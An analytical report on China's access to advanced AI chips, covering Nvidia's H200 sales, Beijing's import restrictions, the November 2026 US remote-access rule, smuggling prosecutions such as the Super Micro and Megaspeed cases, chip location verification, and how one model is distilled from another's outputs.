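Reuters also reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, which roughly fits that estimate. With 10,000 H200s, a company could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days if the chips spent 40% of their time on useful arithmetic. That is slow for a frontier model, but the same chips could train a model the size of Meituan's LongCat-2.0 in about a month.

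Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a far larger number of chips, about 600,000 H200s, was in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Based on published arithmetic speeds, those chips have about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026.

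The reported stock of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the licensed sales in the latest quarter. Some may have been sold earlier, Nvidia may not yet have counted all of them as revenue, or the sources' figure may be too high. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips should already have passed US controls. They still need Beijing's approval.

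On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) connects the halt to Huang's departure and to the new US rule on rentals. Politics may well have played a part. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop sending more chips, because its customers couldn't collect 600,000 chips.

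### Beijing's restrictions

China has no published law against buying Nvidia chips. Officials have instead used warnings, private instructions, customs checks and conditions on state funding to discourage purchases, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources.

The campaign became visible on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. US lawmakers had proposed tracking devices for exported chips, and the regulator asked whether the H20 contained a "backdoor". Nvidia denied it. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports more strictly, at first to enforce the instructions on Nvidia's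 China-specific chips and later to catch smuggled chips as well.

State-funded data centres face a stricter policy. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new projects receiving any state money could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Local governments help pay for many Chinese data centres, so the policy reserves a substantial market for Huawei and its domestic rivals.

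Private companies have been less willing to give up Nvidia, and prices give some idea of demand for its chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* cites a university purchase in October 2026 at 437,350 yuan, or about $65,000, per H200 card, more than twice the $30,000 assumed above. It also cites a quote for an eight-chip server at about three times the price a year earlier. One purchase and one quote are limited evidence, and the worldwide memory shortage has also raised prices, but buyers probably wouldn't pay this much for hardware they could easily replace.

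Beijing seems to be rationing the H200 rather than banning it. It lets a few companies have about 10,000 each, which helps the country's best developers train models while leaving most of the demand to Chinese chipmakers. If that is the aim, American sales do little to weaken Huawei and mostly add to China's total computing power.

### Training on chips in other countries

Import controls on either side don't affect a chip that never enters China. A Chinese company can send its data abroad, train a model there and bring back the trained model. Even a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fits on one large solid-state drive.

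The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet would have taken months. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre, which would hold about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server.

Other reported cases are larger or involve newer chips:

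- **Indonesia:** INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that the telecoms company Indosat had bought for a data centre in Jakarta, according to the Wall Street Journal.
- **Japan:** Tencent gained access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka through Datasection, a Japanese company, according to the Financial Times.
- **Malaysia:** ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips through a cloud company called Aolani, according to the Wall Street Journal.

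The Financial Times also reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asia, and that such training had increased after Washington restricted the H20 that April. Renting chips abroad gives Chinese companies better hardware than Washington or Beijing allows them to import. It doesn't suit every job, because Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad.

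Renting was lawful because of how BIS defined an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the US law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and repeated that view in 2014. According to the firm, BIS regarded shipping hardware or transferring software code as an export. A foreign customer who only used software on someone else's server, and could not download it, received neither hardware nor code.

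The owner of the chips still had to follow the rules on where they could go and who could own them. A Tencent subsidiary in Japan would have needed a licence to buy a Blackwell chip, but Datasection could buy thousands and rent them to Tencent. However, BIS warned in May 2025 that companies might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial models.

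BIS now seems less sure that all the earlier arrangements were lawful. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past deployments. Data centre operators could face penalties for contracts they signed based on the older opinions.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule's official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to "super intelligence" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents. The main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo,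 such as China. This applies wherever the data centre is located. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the restriction as covering data centres in embargoed countries, which would make it almost useless against rentals in Malaysia or Japan.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. With the H100's TPP of about 15,800, the limit is

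$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. About 300 Blackwells are enough, or slightly more than four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At the speeds Nvidia publishes for Rubin, it would take two 72-chip racks to exceed the limit.

All the rentals described above would need a licence. The engineers in Kuala Lumpur were using about three times the threshold if their chips were H100s. INF Tech's share in Jakarta is nearly eight times the threshold, Tencent's up to 50 times, and ByteDance's planned cluster about 120 times.

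A cluster just below the limit is still useful for smaller projects. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, several times the amount used to train China Telecom's small TeleChat3 model. The same cluster would take more than ten years to complete a frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations.

BIS anticipated that an operator might split a large cluster among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. An operator with five connected sites therefore can't give a Chinese customer 700 H100s at each. Completely separate sites may still count individually. They would be poor for pretraining but could handle inference, including inference for reinforcement learning.

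The control still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre operator buys them for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had nothing to do with the original export. US-made chips also remain covered inside a foreign-made server, however small their share of its value.

Operators that were providing this much computing power before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case.

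Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt because BIS doesn't think they pose the same threat. This exemption could be very valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba. But an accelerator that runs a recommender system can also train a language model, and an operator who rents out whole servers may not be able to tell which one a customer is doing.

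### Five countries and the chip factories

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS says chips sent to these countries have a higher than normal risk of being diverted to forbidden buyers. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

Companies with US headquarters or a US parent don't need the licence if the reporting requirements are met. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says those companies must file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The exception makes it easier for Microsoft to equip a data centre in Malaysia than for a Malaysian company to do so. American operators are still subject to the remote-access provision, so Microsoft would need a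 licence to rent a large cluster there to Alibaba.

In January 2025, three months after the discovery of a TSMC die in a Huawei accelerator, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under this rule, a chip factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre processor unless it has specified evidence to the contrary, such as the designer's approved status or a trusted packaging company's confirmation that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion).

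The November rule removes some of those options, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS wants to stop companies based in countries that need a licence for AI chips from having similar chips made to order in a third country. A Chinese-owned design company in Singapore will find it harder to convince TSMC that its order is harmless. This should reduce the risk of another case like Sophgo's, but it also adds to demand for SMIC's limited capacity.

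### The arguments over the rule

BIS's best argument is consistency. It calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", and the old rules were hard to defend. Tencent needed a licence to buy a single Blackwell chip but could rent thousands without one. A model trained on rented chips is just as capable, so if the controls are meant to limit what Chinese developers can train, they shouldn't depend on who owns the hardware.

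Enforcement is much harder, because a data centre operator knows who signs the contract but may not know who owns or controls that company, and a Chinese developer could rent through a reseller. BIS has tried to address this by covering indirect access and requiring operators to investigate who owns their customers. "Knowledge" in US export law also includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an operator can't simply avoid asking. Even so, BIS relies on companies in dozens of countries to do most of the checking, and they lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away.

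Supporters can answer that large rentals are easier to police than smuggled chips. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators needs a building, a large power supply and regular spare parts. Its owner will probably also want Nvidia's next generation of chips, so the US government can influence the owner by threatening to cut off future supplies, even where it can't inspect the site. That threat is weakest against an operator that set up a company to run one cluster for one Chinese customer.

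Foreign governments have different objections. The AI Diffusion Rule, the previous attempt at a worldwide system, provoked protests from US partners and the chip industry. The new rule puts far fewer countries under a general licence requirement, but it singles out five that have been trying to attract data centre investment and gives American companies an advantage over local ones. BIS also says that if countries tolerate evasion, it may impose import restrictions on them or lower their status in the US export system. Such threats could lead Malaysia or Singapore to check shipments more strictly. They could also persuade those governments that relying on American chips is politically risky, which would help Huawei once it has chips to spare for export.

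The way the rule came about won't reassure them. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan that he had never seen another agency write a BIS rule. BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments, as Johnson notes, though it will accept them until January. The week before the rule appeared, Huang resigned after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Stan notes that Washington suspects Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, of helping Nvidia chips reach China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The policy may still be right, but the haste makes it more likely that definitions such as "linked data centers" will need revision.

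Huang made the commercial case against tighter controls for years, and in April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia's results weaken the claim that it needs those sales. Its revenue in the latest quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier, even though licensed sales to China were only about 2% of its data centre business. That share understates what Nvidia could lose under the new rule, because a Malaysian company's purchase doesn't count as a Chinese sale even if the chips are for ByteDance. At $40,000 each, the 36,000 Blackwells planned for ByteDance would bring in about $1.4 billion. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, other customers will probably buy those chips. If demand weakens, the lost Chinese business will cost it more.

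Critics also say the rule will push Chinese companies towards Huawei, and shares in Chinese chipmakers rose after the announcement. In the short run, though, Huawei can't make many more chips to meet the extra demand, because it is short of memory and processor dies. It can charge higher prices and spend the profits on development, and it gains customers whose engineers will help to improve its software. These benefits take years to produce better hardware, while a developer that loses a rented cluster in Malaysia has less computing power within months.

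Beijing's conduct is the main problem for the argument that US sales keep China dependent. It discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington approved the chip, and it is now holding back hundreds of thousands of H200s. The argument is stronger for rented chips, because Chinese developers have kept writing software for Nvidia hardware abroad even as their government restricted it at home. The November rule could end this practice for the companies that depend on it most. Its effect will depend on licensing, because BIS reviews applications case by case and can approve most of them or almost none.

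## How banned chips are smuggled into China

A Chinese company that can't lawfully buy or rent the chips it wants may still get them from smugglers. The largest US prosecution involves about $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought as much computing power as 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The court cases show in some detail how the trade works, but they are a poor guide to its size because they cover only the schemes that investigators found.

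### The route of a diverted server

Some smugglers carry chips by hand. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a Chinese student who flew home from Singapore with six Nvidia chips in his luggage, for a fee of about $100 per chip. But a developer training a large model needs thousands of chips, and manufacturers usually install them in groups of eight in servers that weigh more than 100 kilograms. Smugglers therefore ship large orders as ordinary freight, with false paperwork.

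Prosecutors have described the route most fully in the Super Micro case. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from March 2026, they allege the following sequence:

1. The defendants, working with brokers who had customers in China, got a company in South-East Asia to order servers from the American manufacturer. Prosecutors call this buyer Company-1.
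2. Company-1's executives and the defendants prepared false documents naming Company-1 as the end user, the organisation that would run the servers.
3. The manufacturer shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to its own site in Taiwan and then to Company-1 elsewhere in South-East Asia.
4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes.
5. The boxes went to customers in China.

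Smugglers have shipped chips through countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because, until the November 2026 rule, local companies there could generally buy advanced Nvidia chips without a US licence. The paperwork for the first leg could therefore look normal. The offence was hiding the real customer and sending the servers on to China without a licence.

Smugglers can make large profits. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that a rack of eight Blackwell B200 chips sold in China for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50% more than in the United States. Buyers paid the premium even though Nvidia doesn't service smuggled hardware.

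### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer". Prosecutors charged each man with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five years each.

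Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of goods from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and many reports wrongly describe that whole amount as smuggling. The US Department of Justice gives a separate value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it says at least $510 million worth went to China. If an eight-chip server cost about $350,000, that would be nearly 1,500 servers, or 11,700 chips, in a few weeks. At the same price, all of Company-1's purchases would amount to about 57,000 chips. Prosecutors say the servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s, but the public figures don't break down the total by chip type.

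Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, and put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. They say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying.

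Prosecutors allege that the defendants also filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to show auditors, and used some of them during a company audit in August 2025. Before a US Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas. Such replicas can pass an inspection that only counts boxes and checks serial numbers, so inspectors need to switch the machines on as well.

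Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts: the three original conspiracy charges and one of conspiring to obstruct justice. His plea makes it much harder to argue that the diversion never happened, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang knew.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence. Chang is still a fugitive.

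Super Micro isn't a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company and broken its rules. Super Micro cut ties with them, and its independent directors began an investigation that also covers its wider export compliance. The allegations partly support both Super Micro and its critics, since its compliance staff raised the right questions but one of its most senior executives allegedly worked against them.

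### Megaspeed and the superseding indictment

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that split from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia technology and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped chips reach China. At the time Megaspeed was generally allowed to rent out chips in South-East Asia to Chinese customers, but not to ship them to China.

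On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment that replaces the March one and ties Megaspeed to the case, though they haven't charged the company itself. The new indictment adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

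They allege that Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, paid for Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. He faces the same three conspiracy charges as the others. US authorities describe him as a fugitive and believe he is in China.

The new evidence is mostly text messages. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted account based on official documents and press reports, gives the most detail. The server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed couldn't pass the server maker's checks, and that Liaw then asked Sun to use a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao. Liaw allegedly wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight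 chips per server, such an order would contain more than 8,000.

Around 1 April Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business", and in July urged him to order 256 servers quickly. If the messages are genuine, they are strong evidence that Liaw knew who the customer was, but weaker evidence of how many servers were delivered, because a request to place an order doesn't show that the servers arrived.

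Company-1 and Megaspeed are probably different companies, because the manufacturer sold Company-1 hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in April and May 2025, when Megaspeed reportedly could not pass the manufacturer's checks. Treating the whole $2.5 billion as Megaspeed's purchases would therefore be a mistake.

The alleged military links are serious but indirect. Prosecutors say that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, and that the customers in China included a conglomerate with military ties. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes chips as going to "the Chinese military", but the US attorney's statement it quotes refers only to customers with military ties. Prosecutors haven't publicly identified a weapon or military project that used the servers.

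Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement (Combs, 2026, *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims*). Prosecutors don't accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part in the scheme.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang has since said that this was because Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes. But in late 2025 Nvidia was still telling reporters that its visits had found Megaspeed running a small commercial cloud within the rules. Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Nvidia left Megaspeed's refusal to open the boxes out of its public reassurances, though it was a good reason for suspicion, if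 not proof of smuggling.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

The investigation became a crisis for Nvidia in November 2026, when Huang admitted an affair with Alice Huang, who had led Megaspeed until 2025 and is not related to him. Some US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, but the attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Prosecutors don't name her in the new indictment or accuse her of wrongdoing, though they refer several times to an "Owner-1" who seems to match her description.

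Huang resigned on 12 November. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) notes that the New York Times had also reported an affair with an Nvidia executive who worked under him, so Megaspeed may not have been the only reason. Five days later, the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) confirmed the government's investigation of the company.

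Huang was absent for 11 days. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump publicly called for his return (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that officials had no evidence that Huang broke the law. Trump also wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

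Huang still faces congressional investigations. He told senators under oath that he had continued the relationship after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and after learning that Singapore authorities had detained Alice Huang. He also said that Nvidia struggles to prevent diversion because it probably happens at its "customer's customer's customer". That fits the route described in the court papers, but Nvidia knew enough about Megaspeed to stop selling to it directly.

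Huang was much more dismissive of smuggling in May 2025, when he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that Nvidia's largest systems weigh nearly two tons. Prosecutors now allege that $510 million of servers went to China in the weeks before he spoke.

### Other prosecutions

Most of the other public cases are smaller. The table gives each case's legal position when the authorities announced it.

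| Case | Announced | Hardware | Value | Position at announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | February 2025 | Dell and Super Micro servers, thought to contain Nvidia chips | About $390 million | Three men charged |
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | H100s and other Nvidia processors | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; H100 and H200 shipments stopped | $3.9 million received from China | Four people charged |
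| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | December 2025 | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million exported or attempted | One man and his company had pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | March 2026 | Controlled chips from a Californian company | Millions of dollars | Three people charged |

In the Operation Gatekeeper case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling and unlawful exports. Prosecutors said Hsu had received more than $50 million that originated in China. They alleged that another defendant's workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with ones for an invented brand. The authorities announced the case on 8 December 2025. That day, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, one of the chips in the case, though his decision didn't legalise earlier shipments.

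The Singapore defendants face fraud charges because Singapore doesn't generally enforce other countries' export controls. Prosecutors allege that the men lied to suppliers about where the servers would end up. The servers went to Malaysia, but when the authorities announced the case, they hadn't established whether that was the final destination. The case is therefore weaker evidence of smuggling into China than the US cases, despite its size.

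In the newest of these smaller cases, the US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants sought chips to ship through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). They are charged with conspiracy, which doesn't require the chips to have reached China. Adding up the values in all these cases would overstate the value of the chips that got there.

### How many chips get through

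Estimates of total smuggling have to rely on indirect evidence. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They based these figures on public reporting and their own judgement about how much it misses, so the range is more informative than the median.

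In July 2025, the Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 that April. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved. At the prices it reported for B200 racks, $1 billion would buy 16,000 to 19,000 chips. Contracts are better evidence than traders' claims, but they may still overstate the total if the same server was sold several times, or understate it because reporters can't see every sale.

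Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about two and a half H100s.

The three estimates are roughly compatible. The B200s that $1 billion would buy have the computing power of about 40,000 to 48,000 H100s. If smugglers kept up that rate throughout 2025, they would have brought in 160,000 to 190,000 H100 equivalents. Adding the CNAS median for 2024, and treating each of those chips as an H100, gives a two-year total of 300,000 to 330,000, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. For Epoch AI's median to be right, smugglers must have brought in considerably more than the Financial Times found, which is possible because the newspaper described its figure as a minimum.

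The Super Micro case makes the lowest estimates harder to believe. If prosecutors are right about the $510 million batch, one group diverted more chips in a few weeks of 2025 than the low end of the CNAS range for all of 2024. If all $2.5 billion of servers reached China, they would account for 9% of Epoch AI's median estimate assuming every chip was an H100 or H200, or 22% assuming every chip was a B200.

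Analysts also have trouble separating smuggling from lawful renting. If a company in Singapore buys 10,000 chips for a Chinese customer, Nvidia's sales figures look the same whether the customer rents the chips in Malaysia or has them smuggled into China. The figures can also mislead because Nvidia has recorded sales by the customer's billing address. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025, but Nvidia said that less than 2% involved shipments to Singapore. The 18% figure therefore isn't evidence that chips billed to Singapore but shipped elsewhere went to China.

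### DeepSeek's alleged Blackwell chips

US officials have accused DeepSeek of using smuggled hardware. In June 2025 an official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to get more chips. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

In December 2025, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that smugglers had installed Blackwell chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, waited for suppliers to inspect them, then dismantled the servers and sent the parts to China for DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea far-fetched, but promised to follow up any tips.

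In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells. The official said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the company was expected to remove technical signs that it had used American hardware. The location matters because training on Blackwells abroad could have been lawful, but Washington had never licensed their sale to China.

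The official wouldn't explain how the government knew this. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek didn't respond. China's embassy in Washington didn't address the claim, but criticised the United States for defining national security too broadly and politicising trade.

The accusation is plausible but unproven. DeepSeek prefers Nvidia chips for training, and the Super Micro case suggests that smugglers can deliver them in bulk. But the accusation comes from two sets of unnamed sources, who may be relying on the same intelligence, and no public court case has traced a Blackwell chip to DeepSeek. Shipping records, photographs of the servers or testimony from a supplier would make the claim much stronger.

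### Inspectors, location checks and rewards

BIS has few people to check where chips go. Grunewald and Fist found that it had only one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia. Congress has since increased the agency's budget by more than a fifth, to about $235 million for 2026, but BIS also has to police many other goods. For more officers to help, they would need to be able to tell working servers from replicas.

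A chip could help to prove its own location. In the most widely discussed method, a trusted server sends it a random challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

$$\text{distance} \leq \frac{\text{round-trip time} \times 200\ \text{km/ms}}{2}$$

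A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. The round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there. A replica couldn't produce the signed response.

The method can more easily confirm that a chip is where it should be than prove that it was smuggled. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or a congested network, and a chip that doesn't reply may be in China, broken or still in its box. The checks also need trusted servers near the places where chips are supposed to be, and would be less useful close to China's borders. They depend on the secret key staying secret. Even a perfect location check can't identify who is using the chip remotely.

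Nvidia developed optional location-verification software in 2025, starting with Blackwell chips. Honest data-centre operators can use it to show that they still have their hardware, but smugglers have no reason to install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips exported from the United States, starting 180 days after the bill became law. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

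Nvidia opposes compulsory tracking or remote shutdown features, arguing that they would create weaknesses hackers could exploit and damage trust in American products. The hacking objection applies more strongly to shutdown features, since a timing check doesn't need to be able to switch a chip off. But tracking still carries a commercial risk. China's internet regulator cited US tracking proposals when it questioned Nvidia about the H20, and other governments may also dislike having a foreign supplier monitor their data centres. The act would also do little about chips that smugglers have already delivered.

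Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines BIS collects using their information. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale, so a whistleblower who reported a $100 million shipment could earn $20 million to $60 million. Much of the evidence in the Super Micro case comes from private messages, which an insider could hand over long before an inspector found an empty warehouse. But the reward depends on BIS collecting the fine, and a front company abroad may have few assets that BIS can reach. BIS would be more likely to collect if the tip also exposed a manufacturer or bank with money in the United States.

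## How one model is trained on another's outputs

Chinese developers can also use American technology without obtaining a chip. They can pay for access to a US model and distil it, which means training their own model on its saved answers. Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the one trained on them the student. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated uses of US models' output.

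Distillation is also a routine and legitimate method. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). US companies object when competitors distil their models without permission, and they accuse several Chinese developers of doing this.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

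The method got its name from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to train large, slow models and then run small, fast ones that were nearly as good. Their models sorted images or sounds into categories. Such a model gives each category a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together.

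The probabilities of the wrong answers are useful to the student. Hinton and his co-authors point out that a model is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's scores for a picture of a BMW are 10 for car, 4 for truck and 2 for carrot. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.03%, so the difference between truck and carrot hardly affects training. At a temperature of 5, they are 67%, 20% and 13%, and the student can learn from that difference.

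The student's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

$$L = (1-w)\,T^2\left(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\right) + w\left(-\log q^{*}_{c}\right)$$

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, both at the same high temperature, T. The first part is smallest when p and q match. The second is ordinary training on the correct answer, c, using the student's probability q* at a temperature of 1. The weight w is usually small. Raising the temperature weakens the first part's effect on training by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that part by T² to compensate.

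On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 with distillation. Its teacher made 67, so distillation closed about 91% of the gap. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

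A language model also produces a probability for every token that could come next, so a developer who owns the teacher can use the same loss at each position in a text.

### Training on text alone

Outside customers usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send prompts and receive answers. They get the text the model produced but generally not the full probabilities behind it. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives the loss for this case:

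$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The x's are the tokens of the teacher's answer, N is the number of predictions, and p is the student's probability for the token that the teacher generated. The lower that probability, the larger the loss. Developers use the same loss to train on text written by people, so they need no special software for distillation.

The student gets much less information this way. If the teacher was 60% likely to continue with "so" and 30% likely to continue with "therefore", the buyer sees only one of those words. The buyer could estimate the proportions by asking the same question many times, but would pay for every answer. Text does have the practical advantage of working even if the two models split words into different tokens.

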